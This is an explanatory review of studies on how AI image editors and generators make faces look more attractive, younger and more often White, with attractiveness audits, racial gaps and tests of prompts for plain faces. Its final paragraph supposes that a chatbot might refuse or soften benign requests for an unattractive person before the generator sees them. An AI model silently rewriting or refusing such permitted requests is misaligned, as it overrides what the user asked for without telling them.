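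*A Large-scale Evaluation of Text-guided Models for Facial Editing* uses requests much closer to what an ordinary user might type. Six editors released in 2024 and 2025 produced its roughly one million images from just over 1,000 celebrity photographs in two collections, CelebA and CelebSET. Each photograph went through four edits in a row, each applied to the result of the last. One sequence asked for a bob cut, then bright red hair, then black hair, then light brown. Other sequences added hats, glasses or facial hair, or turned the head.

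To count unrequested changes, the researchers had a language model record eight features before and after every edit: hair color, hair type, hairstyle, mustache, beard, hat, glasses and head position. If an editor was told to make the hair red and also added stubble, the stubble counted as one unrequested change. On average, they counted about 25 such changes per 100 instructions. Flux-Dev made 64 to 68, probably because its developers built it mainly to generate pictures. The other editors made between 14 and 28.

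Hair edits caused most of the recurring mistakes. Several editors straightened the hair when asked for a bob, or added a handlebar mustache when asked for mutton chops. The researchers attributed this to associations in the training pictures, where bobs are usually straight. An unrequested mustache isn't flattery, and the count can't include changes that might be, such as whitening a celebrity's teeth or removing wrinkles.

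The recorder also made mistakes. It agreed with human annotators on about 80% of the features, which would mean more than one wrong entry per picture. Most of those errors must have repeated from one picture to the next, because otherwise the researchers would have counted far more than 25 changes. But some of the 25 are probably misreadings.

Editors made more unrequested changes to men than to women, and usually the most to dark-skinned men. Given a mixture of requests, Flux Kontext Pro made 41 unrequested changes per 100 instructions for dark-skinned men and 24 for light-skinned men. Two of the eight features are types of facial hair, which may partly explain the higher numbers for men, but not the difference between dark-skinned and light-skinned men. In most of the tests, editors also made more unrequested changes to older faces. On CelebA, Nano Banana made 24 per 100 mixed instructions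 for older celebrities and 16 for younger ones.

*Agent Banana* (2026), which presents a system for editing pictures in several steps, describes an effect that might connect these results. Over several edits, the parts of a picture that nobody asked to change drift toward the generator's usual texture and style, though each version can look perfectly realistic. If faces drift the same way, those least like the generator's usual face should change the most. That would fit the results for older celebrities and dark-skinned men, and the race changes that Seo and colleagues found. An editor could do all this without any tendency to please the user, but it would still make people better-looking if its usual face happened to be attractive.

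### What similarity scores miss

The researchers also measured how well each celebrity's identity survived. If f(face) is a recognition model's list of numbers for a face, the score is the best match between the edited face and several other photographs of the same celebrity:

s = the highest value of cos(f(edited face), f(other photograph))

The cosine is 1 when two lists point in the same direction and 0 when they are unrelated. The researchers then calculated how far the score had fallen from its starting value, s₀, after each of the four edits, and averaged the results:

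average drop = ¼ × [(s₀ − s₁)/s₀ + (s₀ − s₂)/s₀ + (s₀ − s₃)/s₀ + (s₀ − s₄)/s₀] × 100%

If a photograph starts with a score of 0.95 and four successive edits reduce it to 0.80, 0.70, 0.65 and 0.60, the edited pictures average about 28% below the original, and the last is 37% below it. That average is typical of the better editors. In the actual tests, the largest drop came with the first edit, when the editor redrew the real photograph.

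Four of the six editors showed little difference between light-skinned and dark-skinned people on this measure. Flux-Dev was consistently worse at preserving dark-skinned faces. Qwen-Edit also showed some differences by skin tone, but mainly did worse with women. On CelebSET, most editors preserved young faces better than old ones. However, the old group had eight people, all in their fifties, and the pattern didn't clearly appear again on CelebA.

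The result for skin tone probably doesn't contradict Seo and colleagues, although it appears to. Adding round glasses doesn't evoke a stereotype the way "senior executive" does. A recognition model also has to match the same person in sunshine and in a dim room, so a good one will tend to be insensitive to changes in skin tone, including those made by an image editor.

The same goes for many of the changes that make people look better. A recognition model is useful only if it can still identify someone who has slept well, put on makeup or had a flattering picture taken. Retouching can still affect the result. *On the Effect of Selfie Beautification Filters on Face Detection and Recognition* (2021) cites earlier work in which retouched photographs were harder for such systems to match. But the editors in *Localize, Don't Beautify* scored well despite the smoothing. Against the study's rough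 threshold of 0.6 for the same person, the median similarity was 0.80 when they worked from the prompt alone, and the lowest-scoring jaw edit reached 0.76.

Using celebrities makes the problem worse. They tend to be good-looking already, so an editor has less to improve. Their published photographs often involve makeup artists, professional lighting and retouching, and the score depends on the single best match among them. An editor that smoothed an actor's skin might make a snapshot look more like a magazine portrait and so raise the score. The researchers also selected photographs that already had a similarity above 0.95 in one collection, and 0.85 in the other, to another picture of the same person, and few ordinary people have a set of pictures that consistent.

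People can judge likeness instead, but a stranger can only compare two pictures. *Persistent Identity Preservation in Generative Image Models* comes from Phota Labs, which sells a product for keeping faces consistent. In its preference study, only the sitters and people who knew them personally judged the likenesses, on the grounds that a few reference photographs can't convey everything that makes a person recognizable. Friends are probably better judges than the sitters, because people readily accept improved pictures of themselves, but friends can miss changes too, as Smith's boyfriend did.

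### The missing before-and-after ratings

The obvious experiment would be to photograph ordinary people, have an editor change something unrelated to their faces, and ask strangers how attractive they look before and after. Searches of computer-science preprints and the wider web found no study that had done this, with either human raters or an attractiveness predictor. (The searches did not cover medical databases.)

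Several studies come close to testing whether an editor beautifies a face when asked for an unrelated change, such as adding a dog. Gulati, Martinez-Garcia and colleagues (2024), in *What is Beautiful is Still Good*, had 2,748 people rate photographs of 462 individuals before and after an AI beauty filter, but the filter was meant to make them more attractive. Alvero and colleagues also tested a requested improvement, using a "One-tap Enhance" tool on 23 faces, and found that it raised the score from the Chinese-trained predictor by an average of 0.127. If deliberate retouching moves a predictor so little, an accidental improvement could be too small to detect without a large number of faces. Long and colleagues compared pictures of the same people, but their AI headshots were new portraits, not edits of a photograph.

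The missing study would not be difficult to run. It could use Gulati and colleagues' design, with an instruction such as "make the shirt blue" in place of the beauty filter. Each rater should see only one version of a given person, and the researchers should crop the pictures so that the shirt doesn't influence the ratings. They would also need a third version of each picture, with the lighting and sharpness corrected by ordinary software, because people may rate a face higher when the picture is better. And they should report the change for each sitter, since gains for plain sitters and losses for striking ones could cancel out in an average.

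## An audit of 27 image generators against photographs of real people

An image editor that lets faces drift toward its generator's usual face will make people look better only if that usual face is attractive. The tests of editors did not measure this, but Alvero and colleagues measured the attractiveness of faces from 27 image generators released between 2022 and 2026. Several came from the same families as the editors, such as FLUX.2, Qwen-Image and Nano Banana. The generators worked from text alone, so the results apply to invented faces, not to likenesses of real people.

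### The prompts, the photographs and the predictors

Every generator received the same request: "Generate an image of a [demographic] [sex] [career]." A second sentence asked for a person facing the camera with the whole face visible. The blanks took these terms:

- **Demographic:** one of six broad groups (Black, White, East Asian, South Asian, Middle Eastern/North African or Hispanic/Latino) or one of eight nationalities (American, Brazilian, Ethiopian, German, Indian, Korean, Mexican or Nigerian).
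- **Sex:** female or male.
- **Career:** doctor, lawyer, veterinarian, pharmacist, cook, construction worker, nurse or retail worker.

With five images for each combination, each generator produced 14 × 2 × 8 × 5 = 1,120 images. Other prompts left out one of the three terms, which brought the total to about 1,900 images per generator and 51,300 across all 27.

None of the prompts mentioned looks, so any idealization came from the generator. They also contained no information about the user, so the audit can't show whether generators flatter some users more than others. Most prompts were for a worker facing the camera, the sort of picture that stock photography agencies sell, often with professional models. A prompt for a crowd at a bus stop might produce plainer people.

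The team found a usable face in 89,435 of its 94,249 comparison photographs. More than three quarters of the photographs came from FairFace, which Seo and colleagues also used.

Three attractiveness predictors then scored every face. The main one was trained on the dataset from *SCUT-FBP5500* (Liang, Lin and colleagues, 2018), which contains 4,000 Asian and 1,500 white faces that 60 volunteers aged 18 to 27 scored from 1 to 5. The panel was small and very young. Wei, Gulati and colleagues (2026) add in *Happy Young Women, Grumpy Old Men?* that each volunteer rated more than 5,000 faces, so some probably got tired.

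The second predictor was trained on *MEBeauty* (Lebedeva, Guo and Ying, 2022), a collection of about 2,500 faces from six ethnic groups, rated for attractiveness from 1 to 10. The current release has ratings from 593 people. Alvero and colleagues used the third predictor, trained on labels of celebrity photographs, only as an extra check because it was not built specifically to rate attractiveness.

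All three scored generated faces clearly higher when the prompt specified an attractive person than when it specified an unattractive one, so they can at least detect large differences in attractiveness between synthetic faces.

### How large the gap is

On both main predictors, 24 of the 27 generators produced faces that scored above the photographs. The exceptions were Google's Nano Banana Pro and Nano Banana 2 and xAI's Grok Image. The average gap across all 27 was 1.23 standard deviations on the SCUT predictor, 0.94 on MEBeauty and 0.43 on the celebrity labels. On SCUT, Playground 2.5 scored 2.25 standard deviations above the photographs, while Grok Image was level with them. The 18 openly downloadable generators averaged 1.49 on SCUT, about twice the 0.72 average of the nine consumer products.

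If both sets of scores followed bell curves of equal spread, a gap of 1.23 would put 89% of generated faces above the average photograph. But the spreads aren't equal. The generated faces had 1.53 times the variance of the photographs on SCUT, so their standard deviation was √1.53, or about 1.24 times as large. A rough correction is:

share above the average photograph = Φ(1.23 ÷ 1.24) ≈ 84%

Here Φ(x) is the share of a normal curve that lies below x standard deviations. On MEBeauty, where the variance was 2.79 times as large, the same correction lowers the share from 83% to 71%. (The calculation treats the photographs' standard deviation as the unit, which is close enough because the photographs outnumber each generator's faces by almost 50 to one.)

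The wider spread also puts more generated faces at the very top. By the same rough method, about 26% of generated faces would score more than two standard deviations above the photographs' average on either predictor, compared with about 2% of photographs. On MEBeauty, more generated faces would also score very low, with about 4% falling more than two standard deviations below that average, compared with about 2% of photographs. Some of the extra spread comes from pooling 27 generators with very different averages.

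To see how high the best faces score, the team also scored 14,917 profile photographs of professional fashion models. The photographs came from *Cultural evolution of beauty standards* (Boucherie, Kumar and colleagues, 2026), which found that fashion and advertising had become more diverse over 25 years while the typical model's physique stayed the same. The fashion models scored higher than the generated faces on average, by 0.85 standard deviations on SCUT and 0.60 on MEBeauty. Even so, 23% of the generated faces scored above the median fashion model, and the average face from Playground 2.5 scored above the average fashion model on both predictors.

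Among faces from prompts for women, 37% scored above the median model. The MEBeauty predictor may account for part of the difference, since it scored generated women almost a standard deviation above generated men. The comparison with models gives a useful indication of scale, but it doesn't show that a third of the generated women could work as models, because it relies on predictors and because fashion agencies choose people partly for height and figure, which don't affect a face score.

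### Which real people to compare with

Alvero and colleagues repeated the comparison separately for each of the six collections of photographs and averaged the results over the 27 generators. A positive number means the generated faces scored higher.

| Photographs | SCUT predictor (d) | MEBeauty predictor (d) | Celebrity labels (d) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chicago Face Database | 1.98 | 1.08 | 0.39 |
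| IdenProf | 1.82 | 0.80 | 1.00 |
| Face Research Lab London Set | 1.52 | 0.70 | −0.22 |
| FairFace | 1.37 | 1.13 | 1.26 |
| SCUT-FBP5500 | 0.48 | 0.18 | −0.98 |
| MEBeauty | 0.06 | 0.02 | −0.78 |

The gap on the two main predictors is practically zero against the MEBeauty photographs and less than half the overall figure against the SCUT photographs. Researchers assembled both collections to study beauty, which requires plenty of attractive faces. The collections may therefore contain more attractive people than a random sample would, and so represent the public poorly.

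FairFace has the opposite problem. Its photographs come from Flickr, and a blurry holiday snap will probably score lower than a sharp portrait of the same person. But picture quality can't be the main explanation, because the standardized portraits from Chicago and London produced even larger gaps on the SCUT predictor. People in standardized portraits usually pose with little styling or expression, though, which may make them look plainer than usual. IdenProf, which shows people in various professions, is the closest match to the prompts, and it gave gaps of 1.82 and 0.80. Another set of 10,168 photographs of American adults gave gaps of 1.50 and 1.12.

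The generated faces score above photographs of ordinary people on both main predictors, but the figure of 1.23 depends on which photographs are used for comparison and mostly describes the distance from FairFace. The celebrity labels are less useful here because their result changes sign from one collection to another.

Age probably accounts for some of the gap too. The main comparison did not adjust for age, and FairFace includes people over 70. Wei and colleagues asked eight openly downloadable generators, five of which were also in the 27-generator audit, for a front-facing portrait of "a person," with no age given. In six of the eight, people aged 20 to 39 made up more than 80% of the faces. Showing pharmacists as mostly young still idealizes them, but a generated 30-year-old may be much closer to a real 30-year-old than the overall gap implies.

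### What human raters saw

The strongest evidence comes from the 550 American adults who rated 1,374 of the pictures (760 generated faces and 614 photographs). Each person rated 51 or 52 pictures, so each picture received about 20 ratings. The photographs averaged 3.10 on the seven-point scale.

Twenty-three generators had at least ten pictures in the set, and raters found the faces from each more attractive than the photographs. The gaps ranged from 0.34 points for Stable Diffusion 3 to 2.06 for GPT Image 1.5 and averaged 1.14. All 23 gaps remained statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons. Raters preferred the generated faces among both men and women, and within each of the six broad racial and ethnic categories.

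The three generators with the lowest predictor scores also scored above the photographs with human raters, Nano Banana Pro by 0.37 points, Grok Image by 0.59 and Nano Banana 2 by 0.62. Those are some of the smallest gaps in the study, so these generators do idealize less than most, as the predictors indicated. But the predictor scores had wrongly suggested that they don't idealize at all.

Sexual attraction doesn't explain the ratings. Men who said they were attracted to women still rated generated men 0.85 points above photographed men, and women attracted to men rated generated women 1.37 points above photographed women.

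After rating the pictures, participants looked at them again and could generally tell which were real when offered a bonus for accuracy. In *Recognition of real and artificial intelligence-generated faces*, a separate memory study, participants also judged AI-generated faces more attractive than human ones and could tell the two apart at better than chance. The paper cites an earlier experiment with the opposite result and suggests that the computer-generated faces in that experiment may have looked less realistic.

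People who could spot the generated faces may still have been influenced by how polished the pictures were, since the oval crop around each face preserved its lighting and sharpness. AI headshots gained about 0.2 points for picture quality in Long and colleagues' experiment. The same effect could inflate the ratings here, though 0.2 points is small beside the average gap of 1.14. The advantage might be larger against amateur photographs.

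The raters were all American, so their ratings reflect American tastes. But the SCUT predictor was trained on ratings from observers in China, and its results point in the same direction, so it is unlikely that only Americans would find these faces attractive.

Where the predictors and the raters disagree, Alvero and colleagues rely on the raters. They had decided in advance that their main predictor should correlate with human ratings at 0.50 or higher. It reached 0.48, and even MEBeauty, the best of the three, reached only 0.61. The main predictor had reached 0.92 on unused photographs from its own collection, so poor training doesn't explain the result. It evidently learned what those 60 young volunteers liked in those photographs, and much of that didn't apply to other raters and other faces.

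A near miss of 0.02 matters less than the modest size of all three correlations. The claim is that people find generated faces attractive, so there is little reason to prefer an imperfect prediction of their answers when you can ask them.

### Whether newer releases idealize less

The choice between raters and predictors matters most for the trend across releases. Only Midjourney and OpenAI had a clear series of releases in the audit, and for both, the trend differs between the predictors and the raters.

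| Generator | SCUT predictor (d) | MEBeauty predictor (d) | Celebrity labels (d) | Human raters (points, with 95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Midjourney v6 | 1.19 | 0.90 | 0.54 | 0.97 (0.64 to 1.30) |
| Midjourney v7 | 0.83 | 0.54 | 0.91 | 1.57 (1.25 to 1.89) |
| Midjourney v8 | 0.45 | 0.68 | −0.05 | 1.62 (1.37 to 1.87) |
| GPT Image 1.5 | 1.33 | 1.24 | 0.87 | 2.06 (1.84 to 2.29) |
| GPT Image 2 | 0.74 | 1.15 | 0.05 | 1.81 (1.52 to 2.10) |

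Human ratings do not confirm the improvement shown by the three predictors. Averaged over the predictors, Midjourney's gap fell from 0.88 in v6 to 0.77 in v7 and 0.36 in v8, and OpenAI's fell from 1.15 to 0.65. With human raters, Midjourney's gap grew by two thirds, and almost all of the increase came between v6 and v7. OpenAI's fell slightly, but the intervals overlap and the change could easily be chance.

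Alvero and colleagues suggest, but did not test, that predictors trained on real photographs may miss what makes the newest synthetic faces appealing to people. The separate predictors' results give this some support, because most of the decline comes from SCUT and the celebrity labels. OpenAI's gap hardly moved on MEBeauty, which matches human opinion best. But MEBeauty also scored Midjourney v7 below v6, although people clearly preferred v7, so it has the same weakness to some extent.

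The two methods also used different samples. The predictors scored about 1,900 pictures from each generator, while people rated between 20 and 59 from each of the five in the table. With so few pictures, chance could have distorted the human figures. But based on the published intervals, Midjourney's rise from v6 to v8 is about three times its standard error, so chance is an unlikely explanation.

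Other families don't show much improvement either. With human raters, the gap rose from 0.59 points for xAI's Grok Image (2025) to 1.53 for Grok Imagine (2026). Stable Diffusion has the longest series of releases, and its average gap across the predictors was nearly the same for version 2.1 (0.94) and version 3.5 Medium (0.98).

Doh, Gulati and colleagues (2026), in *Aesthetics as Structural Harm*, compared the same two versions of Stable Diffusion by another method. They had each version generate faces from prompts for "attractive" people, for "unattractive" people, and for people with no adjective, then measured whether the faces from the last group were more like the attractive or the unattractive ones. In version 2.1, they were more like the unattractive ones. In version 3.5, the women's faces had moved closer to the attractive ones, and both men and women looked younger. On one of the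 two similarity measures, most of the men's faces had also moved closer to the attractive ones.

This suggests that the default woman in the newer version is closer to what that version generates when someone asks for beauty. The measure differs from a predictor's score because it uses each version's own standard of attractiveness, which may have changed between versions.

StyleGAN2, a face generator from 2020, scored well below the modern systems on both main predictors, which doesn't support the idea of steady improvement.

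There is no good evidence that image generators in general are becoming less flattering, and human ratings suggest that Midjourney is becoming more so. The audit can't show why any release differs from the last, since developers change the training data, filters, preference tuning and design at once. It also doesn't cover the most recent models, such as GPT Image 2.6 and FLUX 3.

### Who gets the most attractive faces

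Generators make some groups look more attractive than others, as measured by the predictors. Averaged over all 27 generators and three predictors, faces from prompts for White people scored highest, and those from prompts for Black, Ethiopian and Nigerian people scored lowest. The top group varied by predictor, with White faces first on SCUT and Korean faces first on MEBeauty. The bottom three groups were the same on all three predictors, with Nigerian faces last.

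The wording of the prompt also affected scores within broader groups. Nigerian faces scored below Black ones, Mexican below Hispanic/Latino, and Indian below South Asian, while Korean faces scored above East Asian ones.

White faces scored higher than both Black and Nigerian faces on both main predictors in all 27 generators. Occupation hardly affected the gap. On SCUT, the White–Black gap was 0.60 points for doctors, lawyers, veterinarians and pharmacists, and 0.63 for cooks, construction workers, nurses and retail workers.

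The predictors themselves may favor White faces. Hamel and Busch (2025), in *Analysis of Bias in Deep Learning Facial Beauty Regressors*, trained their own predictors on the same two collections and tested them on FairFace photographs. The average scores differed significantly between almost every pair of racial groups, but the differences between White and Black faces were small, at about 0.08 points on SCUT's five-point scale and 0.28 on MEBeauty's ten-point scale.

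Alvero and colleagues ran a similar check with their own predictors and photographs. The table gives the White–Black gap in points on each predictor's own scale, so the rows can't be compared.

| Predictor | Gap in photographs | Gap in generated faces | Gap in generated faces after adjustment |
|---|---|---|---|
| SCUT (1–5) | 0.23 | 0.61 | 0.47 |
| MEBeauty (1–10) | 0.38 | 0.74 | 0.74 |
| Celebrity labels (0–1) | 0.03 | 0.17 | 0.00 |

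The gap in generated faces is about twice as large as the gap in photographs on MEBeauty, and nearly three times as large on SCUT. The team then worked out how much more White faces gained from being generated than Black faces did:

difference in gain = (generated White − photographed White) − (generated Black − photographed Black)

If a predictor scores every Black face lower by the same amount, that penalty cancels out in this calculation. The difference in gain was still 0.73 standard deviations on SCUT, 0.69 on MEBeauty and about 0.45 on the celebrity labels.

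The check would miss one kind of bias. A predictor might respond less to good looks in a Black face than in a White one, so that the same improvement earned fewer points. This is a serious possibility for SCUT, whose training photographs included no Black faces. The three predictors also agreed least on the Black faces. But MEBeauty's training photographs did include Black faces, and it gave nearly the same result, so I would be surprised if this bias were the whole explanation.

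The last column of the table shows how much of each gap remained after the team adjusted for other features of the faces. Adjusting first for apparent age, skin lightness, facial fat and blur lowered the SCUT gap only from 0.61 to 0.58 and did not lower the MEBeauty gap. After the team added 38 more features, including hair, makeup, beards and the size of the nose and lips, 77% of the White–Black gap remained on SCUT and 99% on MEBeauty. For the White–Nigerian gap, the figures were 77% and 88%.

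Both gaps disappeared on the celebrity labels. That result means little, because the same model produced the attractiveness score and the 38 features, so adjusting for the features may also have removed the attractiveness.

The predictors evidently don't just give higher scores to lighter skin. Alvero and colleagues suggest that generators associate beauty with the social category in the prompt more than with particular features. The adjustment can't establish that, because what remains after it could also come from features nobody measured, such as facial proportions or skin quality.

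Black faces are still idealized, though less so if the predictors are accurate. Human raters found the generated faces more attractive than photographs in all six broad categories, including Black faces.

The racial gap can widen even when the overall gap narrows. From FLUX.1 dev to FLUX.2, the overall gap, averaged over the three predictors, fell from 1.10 to 0.50, but the White–Black gap rose from 0.50 to 1.09 points on SCUT and from 0.48 to 1.59 on MEBeauty. Midjourney and OpenAI show no comparable rise, so this may be specific to FLUX.

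Most users don't specify a race, so the generator determines it. *Newer Is Not Fairer* (2026) examined 8,000 pictures of people in various occupations from four releases of Stable Diffusion, and 59% of the people looked White. The share rose slightly, from 56.7% in version 1.5 to 62.0% in version 3 Medium. Wei and colleagues found much larger differences between developers. Three of the eight generators they studied drew White people more than 80% of the time, while Tencent's Hunyuan-DiT drew Asian people about 90% of the time.

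The usual face from many generators is young, better-looking than the faces in ordinary photographs, and quite often White. The audit can't show whether image editors from the same families make sitters look more like this.

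## What generators draw when asked for an ordinary or unattractive person

The prompts in the 27-generator audit did not mention looks, but most of the generators made people better-looking. Idealization is just a default that users can easily override if asking for a plain face produces one. A generator that still returns a good-looking face has failed to follow an instruction, which is a more serious fault.

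Asking for unattractive faces changed the predictors' scores somewhat in the audit, but this doesn't show that the faces look like real unattractive people. Several other tests come closer to showing whether they do. All of them used generators released in 2025 or earlier, some of which developers have since replaced, so the results are partly out of date.

### Prompts for a "normal" and an "ugly" woman

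A study led by Delaney Thibodeau at the University of Toronto, published in *Psychology of Popular Media*, gives a baseline. Her team coded 300 images of bodies and athletes generated by Midjourney, DALL-E and Stable Diffusion, according to University of Toronto's *New KPE study investigates the ideal body, according to AI* (2025). University Affairs' *AI bots push beauty stereotypes* describes 120 pictures from two neutral prompts, "a full-body portrait photo image of a female" and the same for a male. None showed a woman over 40, a bald man or a physically disabled person, and more than 90% of the people had neat, shiny hair, clear skin and symmetrical features.

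The absence of bald men is unlikely to be due to chance. If half the pictures (60) showed men, and one man in ten is bald, there is only about a 0.2% probability that 60 randomly chosen men would include no bald ones.

In 2024, Washington Post journalists Nitasha Tiku and Szu Yu Chen published a test that asked for ordinary looks. According to the online magazine The Persistent, the Post asked three generators for "a full length portrait photo of a normal woman" and got thin, mostly light-skinned women. Some had wrinkles and gray hair but were still attractive, so the word "normal" had some effect on age but apparently little on beauty.

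The prompts for "ugly" women mostly produced two kinds of picture. Some showed beautiful women with slightly messy hair, while others showed grotesque figures with hollow cheeks and eyes set alarmingly far apart. A few of the women were simply old and unkempt. Most real people whom others find unattractive fall somewhere between a model with messy hair and an alien, and the generators seldom drew anyone like that. (These descriptions rest on the impressions of journalists, not on ratings.)

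Asking for a wide nose is a better test than asking for an "ugly" person, because a wide nose is a specific feature that millions of people have. *AI beauty*, a project page that appears to describe the same test, reports that fewer than a quarter of the portraits showed realistically wider features. Many of the others did not follow the instruction or had distorted, cartoon-like faces.

### Hundreds of flattering and unflattering features

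Dinkar, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *Erasing 'Ugly' from the Internet*, tested this kind of request much more systematically. Drawing partly on dermatology sources, they listed parts of the face and other aspects of appearance, such as skin, hair, body type and style. They then had GPT-4 supply positive, negative and neutral adjectives for each, such as "silky," "frizzy" and "curly" for hair. They combined these words with "man," "woman" and "non-binary person" to make 1,496 prompts.

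Two openly downloadable generators, Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large and Freepik's F-Lite, received each prompt both as written and after a small language model had expanded it into a fuller description. Each of the four combinations produced 1,496 pictures, for a total of 5,984. Neither the choice of generator nor the expansion of the prompt made a significant difference to any of the ratings.

The team selected 1,200 pictures and had three people rate each one. Women and non-binary people in the United Kingdom who used Instagram, Snapchat or TikTok could take part, though the published breakdown lists all 60 participants as women.

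- **Skin:** Participants placed 86.5% of the people in the lightest three of six skin types. The third type is roughly a darker white complexion.
- **Age:** They judged 74% to be between 18 and 34, and another 2.4% to be younger.
- **Sexual content:** They gave 22% a score in the upper half of a six-point scale from "safe for work" to "not safe for work." Dinkar and colleagues call this explicit content, but the question also covered sexualized pictures without nudity.

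Participants agreed fairly well about skin and age. Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the agreement expected by chance, was 0.77 for skin and 0.67 for age. They agreed much less about whether someone looked "exaggeratedly ugly" (0.31). Nobody rated attractiveness directly, so the study can't show how good-looking the people were.

Participants scored how well each picture matched its prompt on a scale from 1 to 6. Pictures from negative prompts did not score significantly lower overall than those from positive or neutral ones, although Dinkar and colleagues had expected generators to resist unflattering features. The generators still got some features wrong. A prompt for "a woman with narrow lips" produced women with fuller lips, and some of the men "with deep wrinkles" had none. None of the pictures for "a man with a hooked nose" showed a hooked nose.

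Dinkar and colleagues report that negative prompts consistently produced more sexualized pictures regardless of gender, but their detailed results show this only for men and women. Compared with neutral prompts, negative ones raised the sexualization score by 0.44 points for men and 0.47 for women, a little over a quarter of a standard deviation. For non-binary people the difference was 0.01. Positive prompts raised the score for men even more, by 0.58, so ugliness can't fully explain the increase.

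The paper's word lists also don't include "a wide nose," its example of an ugly trait. The nearest term is "broad," which GPT-4 classed as neutral. Some other labels look arbitrary too, since thin lips counted as negative and narrow lips as neutral.

The team may also have reported these differences in the wrong direction. They compared the groups using a function from the Python package statsmodels, which subtracts the first group's average from the second's, but they interpreted every difference as the first minus the second. Unless the team switched the signs before publication, negative prompts made pictures of men and women *less* sexualized than neutral prompts did.

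The same doubt affects the match scores. Dinkar and colleagues report that, contrary to their expectations, negative prompts for women gave the best matches. If the signs are reversed, those prompts gave the worst matches, as the team had predicted. The figures for skin and age don't depend on this, so they are safer findings.

### Old age, bad character and a missing smile

Some generators depart from their usual young face when a prompt mentions ugliness. Kwon, Yun and colleagues (2025), in *Draw an Ugly Person*, made 624 pictures with ChatGPT, Grok, Midjourney and Gemini in April 2025. They first had ChatGPT list words associated with "ugly" and kept the 13 most frequent. Most, such as "arrogant," "cruel" and "dishonest," described bad character, and only a few described looks.

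The researchers wrote three prompts for each word. For "arrogant," for example, they asked for an arrogant person, a humble person, and an arrogant person "within the context of ugliness." They had each generator produce four pictures per prompt and recorded the apparent age, gender, ethnicity, cleanliness and clothing of the people in them.

For "arrogant," 11 of the 16 pictures showed young adults and one showed a senior. With the context of ugliness added, three showed young adults and five showed seniors. Ages also rose with that context for most of the other words, while the opposite words, such as "humble" and "kind," produced young adults almost every time. The ugliness prompts also produced more people who looked dirty.

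Wrinkles, sagging faces and asymmetry were the usual physical signs of ugliness. The finding about asymmetry is weaker than the one about age, because "asymmetrical" was one of the 13 words. The study also has no attractiveness ratings, and an old face can be handsome.

Doh and colleagues found a related pattern in prompts that didn't mention looks. They generated 26,400 faces, half with Stable Diffusion 2.1 and half with 3.5 Medium, from prompts such as "front photo of a trustworthy Black woman." Besides attractive and unattractive people, the prompts covered four traits (happy, intelligent, sociable and trustworthy) and their opposites, with 200 pictures for each combination of adjective, race and gender.

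The researchers compared the faces' lists of numbers from ArcFace, a face-recognition model, and from CLIP, a model that captures the general content of a picture. They then measured how strongly good traits went with attractiveness:

strength = average correlation between "attractive" and good-trait faces − average correlation between "attractive" and bad-trait faces

A positive result means that the generator draws trustworthy or intelligent people more like its attractive people. This halo effect appeared for nearly every group. In version 2.1, measured with CLIP, it ranged from 0.013 for White women to 0.084 for Asian women. In version 3.5, it averaged 0.049 to 0.055 for women and 0.019 to 0.033 for men, depending on the model used to compare faces.

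These are small differences on a scale where a perfect correlation is 1. Most have p-values below 10⁻¹⁶, but mainly because there are so many comparisons. Pairing 200 faces with another 200 gives 40,000 correlations, which aren't independent because each face appears in 200 of them.

Expression probably explains part of the result. If the people drawn as attractive tend to smile, those drawn as happy and sociable will resemble them for that reason alone. But Doh and colleagues describe the "unhappy" faces in version 3.5 as also older and less groomed, and the women as having no makeup, so a user who asked only for a sad woman would have received an older and plainer one too.

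These changes also caused errors in software that classifies faces by gender. The table shows how often two classifiers labeled the women from Stable Diffusion 2.1 as women.

| Prompt | InsightFace | DeepFace |
|---|---|---|
| No adjective | 80.9% | 51.1% |
| Happy | 84.8% | 68.7% |
| Unhappy | 28.5% | 11.3% |
| Intelligent | 76.2% | 64.0% |
| Unintelligent | 32.8% | 18.5% |

The gap in gender-classification accuracy between happy and unhappy women is 56 percentage points for InsightFace and 57 for DeepFace. InsightFace still recognized only 49.2% of the newer generator's "unattractive" women as women, and only 10% of the Black women in that group. By contrast, men were classified correctly by DeepFace at least 98.5% of the time in every condition.

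Doh and colleagues counted a label as correct if it matched the gender in the prompt, so the generator may have caused some of the errors by drawing unhappy women who look like men. However, a third classifier, FairFace, labeled at least 88.7% of the women correctly for every trait in both versions. So most of the pictures probably do look like women, and the other two classifiers seem to rely heavily on youth, makeup or a smile.

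### Negative prompts and OpenAI's acknowledgment

Some generators accept a negative prompt, which is a list of things to keep out of the picture. In the usual method, the generator makes two predictions at each step of removing noise, one guided by the prompt and one by the negative prompt. It then combines them:

prediction used = N + w × (P − N)

Here P is the prediction for the prompt, N is the prediction for the negative prompt, and w is a weight, usually well above 1. At w = 1 the result is P. A higher weight moves the result past P, further from what the negative prompt describes.

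Freepik's suggested negative prompt for F-Lite includes "deformed," "disfigured face" and "mutation." The suggested negative prompt for Realistic Vision, another downloadable model, includes "ugly" and "gross proportions." Dinkar and colleagues argue that developers actively perpetuate beauty ideals by recommending such lists.

Developers who include "ugly" in their negative prompts are probably trying to prevent drawing errors, since the same lists include "extra limbs" and "poorly drawn hands," which are common faults in generated pictures. But "ugly" can describe both a badly drawn face and a well-drawn plain one, so the list may remove both. It would also work against a request for an ugly person. This study doesn't show how much the word changes faces, because Dinkar and colleagues did not use negative prompts for their own pictures. They could measure the effect by generating the same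 people with and without "ugly" on the list.

OpenAI's *DALL·E 3 System Card* (2023), which covers the risks of an image generator the company has since replaced, acknowledges that the generator by default draws people who fit "stereotypical and conventional ideals of beauty." It adds that such pictures could encourage people to be dissatisfied with their bodies and reduce the variety of body types they see.

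OpenAI treated this default differently from the generator's others. The pictures early users generated had mostly shown young white women, so the company tuned ChatGPT, which rewrote users' requests for DALL·E 3, to specify more diverse people. It measured how often the rewriting added race and gender. The section on body image describes no countermeasure, and the company's list of evaluations includes none for attractiveness.

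### Three reasons a request for a plain face can fail

A generator asked for a wide nose may fail because it can't draw one or because it hasn't learned what the phrase means on a real face. The phrase would be hard to learn if few training captions mention wide noses. Cartoon-like results fit this explanation, because people often mention the size of a nose when describing a caricature but seldom when captioning a portrait. If the problem is only the phrase, the generator may still draw wide noses when the prompt asks for a person from a group in which they are common. Researchers could check this by measuring noses in pictures whose prompts didn't mention them.

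Safety rules may also keep users from getting a picture of an unattractive person. DALL·E 3 had blocklists, and ChatGPT could refuse a request or rewrite it before the generator received it. If ChatGPT changed "ugly" to something kinder, the generator would draw an attractive face even if it was able to draw a plain one. This is plausible for chatbots, but OpenAI doesn't list ugliness among the things it blocked or rewrote.

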